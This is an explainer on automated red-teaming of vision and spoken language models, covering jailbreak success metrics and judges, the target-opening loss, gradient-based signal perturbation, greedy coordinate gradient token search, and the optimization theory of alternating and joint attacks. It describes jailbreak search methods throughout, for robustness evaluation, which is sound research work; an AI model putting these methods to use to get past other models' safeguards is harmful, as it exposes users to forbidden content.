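# How alternating discrete and continuous search shapes the strength of red-teaming attacks

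## What does an automated red team search for when a model takes both text and signals?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before a hostile user does. For a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one piece after another, the fault is usually an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. An input that brings out such an answer is called a jailbreak. People write jailbreaks by hand, but a program called an automated red team can also search for them. It tries an input, measures how close the model came to the forbidden answer, changes the input slightly and tries again.

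Many current models accept signals as well as text. A vision-language model takes an image along with a question, and a spoken language model takes a recording. Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, with no values in between. An image or a recording is a long list of numbers, each of which an attacker can change by arbitrarily small amounts. The attacker therefore has two blocks to work on, the tokens and the signal, where a block is a group of variables that a search updates together while holding the others fixed.

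A robustness claim states that a model or defence withstands a specified class of attackers, and the usual evidence for it is a set of failed red-teaming attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that such evidence is convincing only when the attacker knows the defence, designs the attack to defeat it (an adaptive attack) and has ample computing power. Fixed attacks, or attacks that use little computing power, make robustness look easier to achieve than it is. The paper also sorts attackers by access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output would shift under a small change to each input number. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see either the probabilities of the possible outputs or just the finished text. Gradient search needs white-box access to some model. An attacker who lacks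 that access to the target can search on a surrogate, a similar model whose weights they have, and hope that the resulting attack also works on the target.

### Success rates and judges

The standard score is the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which an attack produces the forbidden behaviour, as scored by a stated judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns one for success or zero for failure. The judge can be a person, a second language model with written instructions, or a list of refusal phrases. With a list, any response that contains none of the phrases counts as a success. The judge is a substitute for the criterion people care about, which is roughly what an expert would rule after checking the response against the developer's policy.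 Experimenters seldom have direct access to that criterion, so the rate they report is an estimate, and the judge used to produce it may be inaccurate.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the responses with three judges. One attack, which translates the request into less widely spoken languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time under phrase matching but 2.7% under a language model with a stricter rubric. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps carry it out. The gap was smaller but still large for greedy coordinate gradient, the standard token search. Its success rate on Vicuna was 90% under phrase matching, 36% under a trained classifier and 34% under the rubric.

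Many evaluations count a request as broken if any of K responses passes the judge, so the measured success rate also rises with the number of attempts, even if no single attempt is more likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 0.01, where this chance rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90.

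Extra attempts also give a faulty judge more chances to err. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human-checked labels and found that their accuracy often fell to near chance on the output of attacks. Attacks that sample many responses gained most from the errors. Human reviewers labelled only responses that a first automated judge had marked as harmful, so the study is strong evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about missed successes. Two search methods can be compared fairly only if they use the same requests, number of attempts and judge. Otherwise, the difference in success rates may have nothing to do with the search.

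### The loss, and why it is only a proxy

Attackers search by minimizing a loss, a number that falls gradually as the model comes closer to complying. The success rate is a poor guide during the search because most inputs fail outright, and attackers can't tell from a failure which change would help.

Suppose a red team starts from a request q and an image or recording x. It appends a string s of tokens to the request and adds to x a signal perturbation d, a bounded continuous change. It also chooses a target t, the opening words of a compliant answer. The loss is

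L(s, d) = −log P(t | q, s, x + d)

where P is the probability that the model begins its response with t. The model writes t one token at a time, so P is a product of one probability per token, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If the model is certain to begin with t, the loss is zero. At a probability of one in a hundred it is about 4.6. The red team wants the pair (s, d) with the smallest loss, subject to two limits: every token in s must come from the vocabulary, and no entry of d may be larger than some ε, so that the altered signal stays close to the original. For an attack meant to work on many requests, L becomes the average over a batch of them.

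In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain why they target the opening of a compliant answer rather than a whole harmful answer. A request has many possible harmful answers, and some may be much more natural for the model than the one the attacker wrote. A complete answer also fits only one request, whereas they wanted a string that works for many. They expected that a model that had begun to comply would usually continue.

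How well an attack's loss predicts its success depends on what each one measures. Lower loss goes with more success when success means producing an exact string and the loss measures the probability of that string. On Vicuna, Zou and colleagues report an average loss of 0.1 and a success rate of 88% for their own method, 0.5 and 25% for an older token search called AutoPrompt, and losses above 2 with no successes for two other methods.

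A low loss is a much weaker sign of success when success means a useful harmful answer. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 attacks on four models and labelled every response by hand. As the final loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete and off-target answers took their place, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Failures remained frequent even when they wrote the target opening into the model's response, which drives the loss to zero without any search, so a weak optimizer cannot explain them. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a cautious hedge and a fully harmful answer can receive the same score, because the loss depends only on the opening.

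A higher loss doesn't always mean a weaker attack, either. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) plots every candidate string from one run against Llama-2, and many of those that jailbroke the model had higher losses than others in the run. When Zou and colleagues tried their strings on models outside the search, success rose during the first half of the run and then declined, while the loss on the source models kept falling slowly. A search method that reaches a lower L therefore doesn't necessarily produce more harmful answers, which have to be measured separately.

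### Changing the signal

With the tokens fixed, L is a function of d alone, and the usual way to lower it is projected gradient descent. Each iteration has two steps. The attacker computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to d and moves d a short distance against it, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Then comes the projection, which returns any entry that has left the allowed range to the nearest value inside it. In the version that Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, apply to sound, the update is

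d ← Π(d − η g / ‖g‖)

where η sets the length of the step and Π clips every entry to the interval from −ε to ε. Suppose the limit for an image is 8 levels of brightness on a scale of 255. If one entry of d stands at 7 and the gradient step takes it to 9, the projection brings it back to 8.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the method the standard attack on image classifiers. Its attacker raises the loss on the correct label instead of lowering the loss on a wanted response, but the search works the same way. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) still describes the method as widely adopted for attacks on vision-language models. Gradient steps lead only to a nearby optimum, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running the same search from 100,000 different starting points, called restarts, for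 each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated, far more damaging perturbations might exist. Their evidence comes from small image classifiers with one continuous block, so it doesn't support the same conclusion for a search that includes tokens.

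### Changing the tokens

Tokens are discrete, so a search cannot change them in arbitrarily small steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens, and about 640,000 of them differ from the current string in a single position. Running the model on all 640,000 at every step would take far too much compute.

Greedy coordinate gradient, the method of Zou and colleagues, uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and then tests a sample of them. It represents each token as a vector with a one at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors gives an estimate, for every position, of how much each possible replacement would lower the loss. The estimate is a linear approximation, but replacing a token is a discrete change, so the estimate can be badly wrong, and the method uses it only to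 choose candidates. In the original experiments, the method kept the 256 most promising tokens for each of 20 positions and drew 512 single-token replacements from them at random. It then ran the model on each resulting string to get the true loss, kept the string with the lowest loss, and repeated the process.

A 500-step run takes 256,000 evaluations for one short string. The published rule accepts the best new candidate even if the current string had a lower loss, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. Krishnan and colleagues therefore keep the best string seen at any point in the run.

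Newer token searches still build on the method. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose an add-on for attacks of this family, arguing that a deep greedy search can miss promising regions of the space of strings. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the wording directly. A failed token search is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed search over an image classifier's pixels, and any attack that combines the two has the same weakness.

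### Four ways to combine the searches

A red team that has both discrete and continuous search must still decide when to use each. A separate attack optimizes only one block, either the text or the signal. The red team may run one such attack on each block and combine the results, but neither search uses the other's result. A sequential attack optimizes one block, freezes it, and then optimizes the other. An alternating attack switches between the blocks repeatedly, optimizing each while holding the other at its latest value. A simultaneous update computes changes to both blocks from the same starting pair and then applies them together.

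| Schedule | Signal during a token update | Tokens during a signal update | Returns to each block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Original or absent | Original request | No |
| Sequential, tokens first | Original or absent | Frozen at the result of the token search | No |
| Alternating | Latest value | Latest value | Yes |
| Simultaneous | Value at the start of the step | Value at the start of the step | Yes |

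The last two rows differ only in one subscript. After k steps, the red team has a string sₖ and a signal dₖ. If it alternates, it first updates the signal to dₖ₊₁ and then compares candidate strings by L(s, dₖ₊₁). If it updates both simultaneously, it compares candidate strings by L(s, dₖ), using the old signal. A joint attack is any attack that optimizes the string and the signal under a shared objective, whether the updates are alternating or simultaneous.

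Papers use "joint" and "simultaneous" loosely, so the only safe course is to read the update rule. Krishnan and colleagues describe their attack on sound and text as simultaneous, but in their pseudocode it updates the sound first and then scores candidate strings against the new sound, so it alternates with one step per block. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, describe concurrent updates from a single gradient computation, but their pseudocode changes the image before it computes the gradient for the tokens.

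*Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that updates the text and image simultaneously. It uses a continuous relaxation, which replaces the choice among tokens with a continuous mixture so that the attacker can follow gradients in the text as well. At each step, the attacker computes one loss from the current text and image and uses it to update both. The loss is the similarity between two internal representations, one of the image and question together and one of the correct answer. The text follows a slightly different objective, with added penalties for clumsy wording and for drifting from the original meaning.

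Alternating attacks differ in how often they switch between image and text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, take 50 steps on the image, then 20 on the tokens, and repeat the cycle 50 times. Unlike switching after every step, this gives each block time to adapt closely to a version of the other input that is about to change. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) switches much faster and evaluates each word substitution against the image it has just updated. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) works sequentially, finishing the text first and then using it to guide the image search. Alternating updates don't always share a goal. In *GhostPrompt* (2026), the image updates work against the text updates, so the attack alternates without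 being joint.

Coordinating the search over strings and signals can help only when the two interact, meaning that the best choice of one depends on the other. If the best string were the same for every signal, and the best signal the same for every string, a red team could search for each separately and combine the results without losing anything. Even when the two interact, an alternating attack may settle at a partial minimum, a pair that no change to the string or the signal alone can improve, although changing both at once might.

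Krishnan and colleagues warn that robustness claims based on attacks through only one input can substantially overestimate the security of a model that takes two. A failed joint attack is better evidence, but it could mean either that no pair (s, d) within the limits breaks the model or that the search missed one that does.

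## What does alternating search guarantee, and where can it get stuck?

Alternating attacks are a new use of an old method called alternating minimization or block coordinate descent. Wright (2015), in *Coordinate Descent Algorithms*, dates it to the beginnings of optimization as a discipline and thinks much of its appeal comes from its obviousness. Each step holds most of the variables fixed, which turns one hard problem into a series of easier ones. The method's theory shows how an alternating attack can fail even when a harmful pair (s, d) lies within its limits.

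### Why the loss never rises

Suppose that an attacker can solve each half of the problem exactly. With the string held at sₖ, the attacker finds the signal dₖ₊₁ that gives the lowest loss of all the signals within the limit. The old signal dₖ was one of the options, so the new loss cannot be higher. The attacker then holds the signal at dₖ₊₁ and finds the best string, sₖ₊₁. The old string was an option too, so

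L(sₖ₊₁, dₖ₊₁) ≤ L(sₖ, dₖ₊₁) ≤ L(sₖ, dₖ)

This argument assumes nothing about the shape of the loss, and it works for tokens as well as signals. The steps don't have to be exact, as long as the attacker keeps the old value whenever the search finds nothing better. But both steps must use the same loss. Adding a penalty for clumsy wording doesn't break the guarantee, because the penalty stays constant while the signal changes. If the attacker draws a fresh batch of requests between steps, though, each step minimizes a different loss, and the loss on any one batch can rise.

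Because the loss never rises and cannot fall below zero, it must level off, though possibly far above zero. An alternating attack that starts from a sequential attack's final pair will end with a loss no higher than the sequential attack's. If it starts elsewhere, it may end with a higher loss.

### Where the search comes to rest

Geissler, Morsi and colleagues (2017), in *Penalty Alternating Direction Methods for Mixed-Integer Optimization*, state a theorem about the pairs themselves, which they take from earlier work by Gorski and colleagues. It assumes that the objective is continuous and that each block ranges over a non-empty compact set, which in ordinary space means a set that is closed and bounded. It also assumes exact steps, and that the block problem the search solves first in each round always has exactly one solution. Under these assumptions, every convergent subsequence of the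 pairs ends at a partial minimum, a pair (s\*, d\*) with

L(s\*, d\*) ≤ L(s, d\*) for every allowed s, and L(s\*, d\*) ≤ L(s\*, d) for every allowed d.

The theorem is stated for subsequences because the search might keep moving among several partial minima without converging to one. If it does, they all have the same loss. Compactness ensures that at least one subsequence converges.

The set of all strings of 20 tokens is compact because it is finite, and any finite set of points is closed and bounded. The loss only has to be continuous in d for each fixed string, since one string cannot approach another gradually. Geissler and colleagues apply the theorem to this kind of mixture, in which one block is continuous and the other is a list of zeros and ones.

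For a finite set of strings, a stronger result holds, even without unique solutions. Let m(s) be the lowest loss that string s can reach with any allowed signal. After an exact signal step, the loss is m(sₖ). If no other string has a lower loss with the new signal, the attacker keeps sₖ, and the pair is a partial minimum. If some string does, the loss drops below m(sₖ), and the search can never return to sₖ, whose loss is at least m(sₖ) with every signal. Since the search can't return to a string it has left, it must stop at a partial minimum after finitely many rounds. However, there are too many possible strings for this to give a practical limit on how long the search takes.

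Stronger assumptions about the objective bring stronger conclusions. If it is continuously differentiable, Geissler and colleagues note, the search converges to a stationary point, where the slope gives no downhill direction even for a move that changes both blocks. If the objective and the set of allowed pairs are also convex, every partial minimum is a global minimum. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and a function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two points on it.)

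Even if the objective were convex, alternating search could stall away from the minimum. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2016) describes a function with sharp creases on which the search stalls at every point of the diagonal x = y except the minimum at the origin. The convex function 2|x − y| + |x + y| behaves this way. It equals 2 at (1, 1), and changing x or y alone raises it, but moving both towards zero together lowers it.

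The loss can't be convex in the tokens, because there is no token halfway between two others. A neural network's loss is not generally convex in the signal either. An attacker can therefore count on a partial minimum at best. It is easiest to see how bad a partial minimum can be in a very small case.

### A trap made of one token and one signal

Let the string be a single token s, either 0 or 1, and let the signal be a single number d between 0 and 1. The loss is 2 + d when s = 0 and 3 − 2.5d when s = 1. The attack succeeds if the loss is below 1, which means the model has more than about a 37% chance of beginning with the target opening. For each token, the loss is linear in d, so the best signal is always at one end of the range and we only need to consider four pairs of s and d.

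| | d = 0 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **s = 0** | 2 | 3 |
| **s = 1** | 3 | 0.5 |

At the starting point (0, 0), the loss is 2. Changing only the token raises the loss to 3, and changing only the signal raises it by the amount the signal moves. Separate attacks on each block therefore find no improvement, and combining their results gives (0, 0) again. Sequential attacks in either order and alternating attacks with any number of rounds also stay there. Yet (1, 1) has a loss of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%. A red team that tried all these schedules from (0, 0) would report a success rate of zero, even though changing the token and signal together breaks the model.

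A different starting point can avoid the trap. Suppose the attacker updates the token first, with the signal at some starting value d. The attacker picks token 1 if 3 − 2.5d < 2 + d, which means d > 2/7. The signal step then moves d to 1 and the attack succeeds. If the attacker draws the starting signal uniformly from the range, one run fails with probability 2/7, or about 29%, and three independent runs all fail only about 2% of the time.

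Restarts have to vary the block whose starting value affects the outcome. If the attacker updates the signal first and exactly, that step overwrites the starting signal, so only the starting token matters. Starting from s = 0, the update sets the signal to 0 and the search stays in the trap, while starting from s = 1, it sets the signal to 1 and the attack succeeds. Randomizing the starting signal therefore doesn't help here if every run begins with token 0.

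With smaller steps, the result still depends partly on the starting point. If the search starts at s = 0 and d = 0.9 and again updates the signal first, an exact step moves d to 0, and the search is trapped. A single step of length 0.1 leaves d at 0.8, and the token then switches to 1. The token still switches after six such steps, which leave d at 0.3, just above the threshold, but a seventh lowers d to 0.2 and the search is trapped. How often an attack switches between blocks can therefore determine where it ends, and solving a block more thoroughly can lead to a worse result.

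In a real attack, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to success. If it is one in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred independent restarts will all fail, so a model may still have harmful pairs even after a long series of failures.

Random escapes have still worked well in integer optimization. Feasibility pumps look for a point that satisfies a set of constraints and has whole numbers in certain positions. They alternate between rounding those positions and finding, among the points that meet the constraints, the one nearest to the rounded point. Geissler and colleagues prove that a feasibility pump without randomness is an alternating minimization of the distance between these two points, so it can stall at a partial minimum where the distance is still above zero. Ordinary feasibility pumps then perturb the rounded point at random, which Geissler and colleagues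 consider crucial to the pumps' performance in practice. Their own method replaces the random perturbations with penalties that grow after each stall, which changes the objective so the search can move on.

An attacker could also avoid the trap by running a full signal search for each token before comparing them, which gives 2 for token 0 and 0.5 for token 1. That takes only two searches here, but a real vocabulary would require a separate search for every candidate string.

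### Cycling

Simultaneous updates don't even guarantee that the loss never rises. In the same example, suppose the attacker starts at (0, 1), finds the best token for the current signal and the best signal for the current token, and then changes both together. The best token for d = 1 is 1, and the best signal for s = 0 is 0, so the search moves to (1, 0). The next update returns it to (0, 1). The search switches between these two pairs forever, at a loss of 3, which is worse than the loss at the trap. An attacker who recorded every pair evaluated would at least have noticed (1, 1), because the token comparison at d = 1 includes it.

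Exact alternation cannot fall into that loop, since each step would have to lower the loss or leave it unchanged. With more than two blocks, however, it can circle without ever settling. The classic example comes from the mathematician M. J. D. Powell, and Wright presents it in this form:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = −(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃) + Σ max(|xᵢ| − 1, 0)²

On the cube whose corners have coordinates 1 or −1, f is −3 at the two corners where all the coordinates agree and 1 at the other six. A search starts just outside one of those six, at (−1.08, 1.04, −1.02), and minimizes f over one coordinate at a time in a fixed order. The first coordinate moves to 1.01, the second to −1.005 and the third to 1.0025. After six steps, the point is back near the corner where it started, but 64 times closer to it. f falls at every step but approaches 1 rather than −3, and the search keeps cycling near the same six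 corners.

This is possible because, exactly at the corner (−1, 1, −1), every value of x₁ from −1 to 1 gives the same f. A tiny difference in the other coordinates therefore sends x₁ from one end of the range to the other. Wright cites a theorem by Bertsekas under which the fixed-order method converges on nonconvex functions if the best value of each coordinate is always unique. He also points out that small perturbations destroy this particular cycle, and that choosing the coordinates in random order should lead to a solution within a few steps.

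Greedy coordinate gradient replaces one token at a time, so an attack that searches over 20 token positions and a signal is closer to a search with 21 blocks than one with two, and a two-block theorem doesn't automatically cover it. With two true blocks, the known failure is milder. *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization* (2020) constructs a smooth convex function on which exact alternation never converges to a single point. This doesn't weaken the attack, because all the limit points have the same loss by the theorem in Geissler and colleagues.

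Requiring each step to lower the objective enough for its length also stops cycling. *Block Coordinate Descent for smooth nonconvex constrained minimization* (Birgin and Martínez, 2021) accepts a step only if it lowers the objective by at least α times the square of the step's length, where α is a small positive number. The objective can fall only so far, so long steps must eventually stop. The test applies even when the search minimizes a block exactly. *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms for smooth nonconvex* (2020) shows for Powell's function that the smaller α is, the more steps the search can spend near the cycle before leaving it.

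Token replacements cannot shrink as signal steps can. In the vector representation that greedy coordinate gradient uses, every replacement has a squared length of 2, so the test would reject any replacement that lowers the loss by less than 2α. An attack that started at a loss of 4.6 with α = 0.01 could make at most 230 replacements before its string stopped changing. The test would prevent endless cycling, but it would also reject small improvements.

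### Saddle points, and why tokens fall outside the best results

In smooth problems, many of the points where a search over one block at a time could stall are saddle points, from which the value rises in some directions and falls in others. One example is the origin of x² + y² − 3xy. Changing x alone or y alone from there raises the value, but at x = y = 1 it is −1. The origin is therefore a poor partial minimum, but a search would almost never end there. The best x for a given y is 1.5y, and the best y for a given x is 1.5x, so each round multiplies y by 2.25 and moves the search away from the origin. The search stays at the origin only if y starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero when y is drawn at random from a continuous range.

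Song, Shen and Shi (2017), in *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers*, prove that methods taking one gradient step in each block in turn reach a local minimum with probability one from a random start. The function must be twice continuously differentiable over the whole space, with a gradient that changes no faster than some fixed rate M, and the step size must be constant and below 1/M. Every saddle must also be strict, meaning that the function curves downwards in at least one direction. Lee and Simchowitz (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, show that a wide range of gradient methods also avoid strict saddles with probability one. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) extends this result to searches that pick the next coordinate at random.

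The proof by Song and colleagues relies on two properties of the update. Near a strict saddle, the update stretches distances in at least one direction, so only a set of nearby points with zero volume can converge to the saddle. The update is also smoothly reversible, so it can't map a region with positive volume into that set. The starting points that lead to the saddle therefore have zero volume.

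Token updates have neither property. A finite set of strings has no directions or curvature, so the definition of a strict saddle does not apply. Choosing the best token is also not invertible, because many signals lead to the same choice. In the example with the trap, every starting signal from 0 up to 2/7, more than a quarter of the range, leads to token 0. If the starting string is random, even a single bad string has a nonzero probability of being drawn. A result about "almost all" starting points is of little use when bad ones are this common.

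Continuous relaxation brings the problem closer to the theorem without removing the trap. Suppose the attacker gives weight w to token 1 and weight 1 − w to token 0, and averages their losses. The relaxed loss is

2 + d + w(1 − 3.5d)

This function is smooth, and its only saddle is at w = d = 2/7, where the loss is about 2.29. A gradient search from a random starting point should not converge to it. But at (0, 0) the loss rises at a rate of 1 in both w and d, so that corner is a local minimum within the allowed range. A gradient search that starts nearby will end there. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only a local minimum.

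### Which assumptions real attacks break

The most important assumption that real attacks break is that each block step is solved exactly. Exact steps can be possible even when one block is discrete. Peng and Vidal (2023), in *Block Coordinate Descent on Smooth Manifolds*, discuss robust point matching, which pairs up two sets of points while estimating the transformation that aligns them. One block consists of yes-or-no choices and the other of continuous numbers, and known algorithms solve each block exactly in a reasonable time. A red team has no such algorithm for either block. Projected gradient descent at best finds a nearby optimum of the signal, if it runs for long enough, and a token search tries a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

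Common implementations also depart from the theory in smaller ways. The original form of greedy coordinate gradient can let the loss rise, so even the basic descent argument fails. The audio attack by Krishnan and colleagues takes steps of the same size however flat the loss becomes, but the saddle results require steps that shrink with the gradient. Clipping the signal to its limits isn't reversible, and Song and colleagues assume a space with no limits. These departures don't make the attacks weak, but they do mean that the theorems' guarantees don't apply to them.

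Some of the theory still holds if the errors have a known size. *Penalty alternating direction methods for mixed-integer optimal control with combinatorial constraints* (Göttlich, Hante and colleagues, 2019) analyses an alternating search in which every block step comes within γ/2 of the best possible value. The search stops when a step improves the objective by no more than γ/2. At that point, changing either block alone could improve the objective by at most γ, because the block error and the stopping rule each contribute at most γ/2.

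In general, an alternating search may never stop, but this one must because the attack loss cannot fall below zero. If the loss starts at 4.6 and γ = 0.1, each step that lets the search continue lowers the loss by more than 0.05, so there must be fewer than 92 such steps.

Nobody knows γ, which is a problem for a red team. Single-token replacements that the search never tested could be far better than anything it found, and strings that differ in several positions could be better still. An alternating attack may therefore stop improving before it reaches a partial minimum, and another string might break the model without any change to the signal.

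## When does theory say that joint search should beat separate search?

A joint attack can always leave one block unchanged. Every attack through one input is then also an allowed pair, so the best pair is at least as good as the best attack on either block:

min L(s, d) over all pairs ≤ min L(s, 0) over strings, and likewise ≤ min L(∅, d) over signals

Here ∅ is the empty string and 0 is the unchanged signal. This property is called nesting, and it holds for any model as long as the limits match. For example, a joint attack that may change brightness by up to 4 levels doesn't include a signal attack that may change it by up to 8, and a joint attack that must append 20 tokens doesn't include an attack that appends none.

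An exact sequential attack starts from the best single-block attack and can only improve on it, but it can't beat the best joint attack. Combining two attacks that were found separately can give a weaker result than using either one alone.

Nesting applies to the true optima, which a search may not find. A joint search can stop at a partial minimum, or use too many steps on one block and leave too few for the other. If a joint attack ends with a higher loss than a single-block attack under the same limits, the joint search has certainly missed a better pair. The red team can prevent this by starting the joint search from the best single-block result and keeping the best pair found. Even then, nesting doesn't determine how much a joint attack gains.

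### When there is nothing to coordinate

Suppose the loss splits into a part for the string and a part for the signal:

L(s, d) = g(s) + h(d)

If the loss is the sum of a term g(s) that depends only on the string and a term that depends only on the signal, the difference in loss between two strings is g(s₁) − g(s₂) for every signal. The best string and the best signal can therefore be chosen independently, so with exact search, separate, sequential and joint attacks all reach the same lowest loss.

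Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model with this structure multimodally additive. It amounts to a text-only model and an image-only model whose scores are added together. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines an interaction as any departure from such a sum, and notes that a mixed second derivative removes g and h and leaves only the interaction. Tokens have no derivatives, but a difference of differences does the same job:

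Δ = L(s, d) − L(s, 0) − L(∅, d) + L(∅, 0)

If Δ is zero for every pair, the loss is the sum of a term for the string and a term for the signal. A red team can compute Δ for a given string and signal with four runs of the model. If the string alone lowers the loss by A and the signal alone lowers it by B, the pasted pair lowers it by A + B − Δ. Pasting is worse than using the stronger half alone whenever Δ exceeds the smaller of A and B. In the trap from the previous section, Δ is −3.5 for the pair that succeeds, even though each half alone raises the loss.

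Discrete optimization uses the same split. Savchynskyy (2019), in *Discrete Graphical Models*, writes the cost of labelling linked parts as a sum of unary costs, one for each part, and pairwise costs, one for each linked pair. If there are no pairwise costs, each part simply takes the label with the lowest unary cost. Pairwise costs make the general problem NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm solves every case.

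A nonzero Δ doesn't always mean that coordination would help. For example, if the loss is the exponential of g(s) + h(d), it can't generally be written as a function of s plus a function of d, but the best string is still the same for every signal.

A combined attack that raises the probability of the target opening by more than the sum of its parts is not evidence that coordinating the searches helped. Because L is the negative logarithm of that probability, adding losses means multiplying probabilities. Suppose a model produces the target opening with probability 0.1%, and the string alone and the signal alone each raise this to 1%. If the loss splits, using both together raises it to 10%, whereas adding the two separate increases would give only 1.9%. A joint search would still find nothing better than this pair.

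### How much do trained models interact?

Hessel and Lee measured how far trained classifiers depart from additivity. They ran each classifier on every pairing of N texts with N images, then replaced each score with its closest additive approximation, which is the text's average over all images plus the image's average over all texts, minus the overall average. On an artificial task that required both inputs, this reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures designed to require both, the model LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on many of seven other tasks, mostly classifying social media posts, removing the interactions reduced performance little or not at all. This was true even for models that could represent interactions and outperformed simpler ones, so a model that can represent interactions doesn't necessarily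 rely on them.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models from two families that take video, sound and text. They estimated how much of the information behind each answer came from video alone, from sound alone, from either one, or only from the two together. Even on questions written to require both, information from a single source dominated, and the models relied more on video. However, when the researchers changed only the instruction, the later layers combined video and sound differently, so text can affect how a model uses its other inputs.

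Both studies used ordinary inputs, but an attacker searches for unusual pairs, for which the interaction could be much stronger or weaker. The results therefore don't show how strongly the two blocks interact in an attack.

### A quadratic example

A small example shows how the gain depends on interaction. Let x be the change in one block and y the change in the other, and let the loss, measured from its starting value, be

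f(x, y) = x²/2 + y²/2 − rxy − x − y

The number r, between −1 and 1, determines how the two blocks interact. Moving one block increases the benefit of moving the other when r is positive and reduces it when r is negative.

With y held at 0, the best x is 1, and the loss f falls to −0.5. By symmetry, optimizing y alone does equally well. Combining the two solutions gives (1, 1), where f = −1 − r. A sequential attack keeps x = 1 and then chooses the best y, 1 + r, which gives f = −1 − r − r²/2. At the true optimum, x and y both equal 1/(1 − r), and f = −1/(1 − r).

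| r | One block alone | Separate, then pasted | Sequential | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.625 | −2 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −2.305 | −10 |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.52 | −0.556 |

The joint optimum beats the pasted result by r²/(1 − r). Joint search gains very little when the interaction is weak. At r = 0.1, the advantage is about 0.011, or 1% of the total reduction. At r = 0.9, the advantage is 8.1, and a sequential attack achieves less than a quarter of the possible reduction.

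At r = −0.8, pasting the two separately found changes together gives a worse attack than changing either block alone. Each search moves its own block by 1 because it assumes the other stays still, but the best pair moves each by only 0.556, so the pasted attack overshoots and ends at −0.2. Pasting is worse than changing one block whenever r is below −0.5. Joint search avoids the overshoot, but its optimum is only 0.056 better than changing one block alone. As r approaches −1, the added benefit of changing the second block approaches zero.

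*Band Together* (2026) describes a related conflict in attacks on recommender systems, where an attacker changes an item's image and text features so that the system promotes it to many users. Different groups of users drive the image and text gradients, so adding the two together can pull the attack in conflicting directions.

The order of a sequential attack matters when one block is stronger than the other. If the last two terms of f become −2x − y and r = 0.5, starting with x, the stronger block, lowers the loss by 4, while starting with y lowers it by 3.625. The joint optimum lowers it by about 4.67.

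### How many sweeps are enough?

An alternating attack can continue from the sequential result. In the original example, the best x for a given y is 1 + ry, and the best y for a given x is 1 + rx. An error in one block therefore becomes r times as large in the other. A sweep, which updates each block once, multiplies the error by r².

At r = 0.5, successive sweeps set y to 1.5, 1.875 and 1.969, approaching 2. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes 4 sweeps at r = 0.5 and 22 at r = 0.9. The gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks faster, multiplied by r⁴ each sweep, because near the optimum the gap depends on the square of the error. At r = 0.9, the second sweep lowers the loss from about −2.3 to −4.95, so an attacker who stopped after one sweep would miss most of the gain.

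Even when convergence is slow, more sweeps may not be worthwhile. At r = −0.8, the hundredfold reduction in error takes 11 sweeps, but those after the first can improve the loss by only 0.036. The number of sweeps depends on the size of r, while the gain also depends on its sign.

*Block Acceleration Without Momentum* (Peng and Yin, 2024) compares exact alternation with ordinary gradient descent, which updates both blocks simultaneously. Its result implies that, in this example, the best fixed-step gradient descent multiplies the error by |r| per step, compared with r² per sweep for alternation. Gradient descent would need 7 steps at r = 0.5 and 44 at r = 0.9. In the paper's least-squares problem, a sweep takes about as much computation as a simultaneous step, because each half of the sweep computes only part of the gradient. This is not true of a neural network, where computing the gradient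 for the tokens alone already requires a backward pass through most of the network, and the same pass can supply the signal's gradient with little extra computation. Two simultaneous steps then take about as much computation as one sweep and reduce the error equally.

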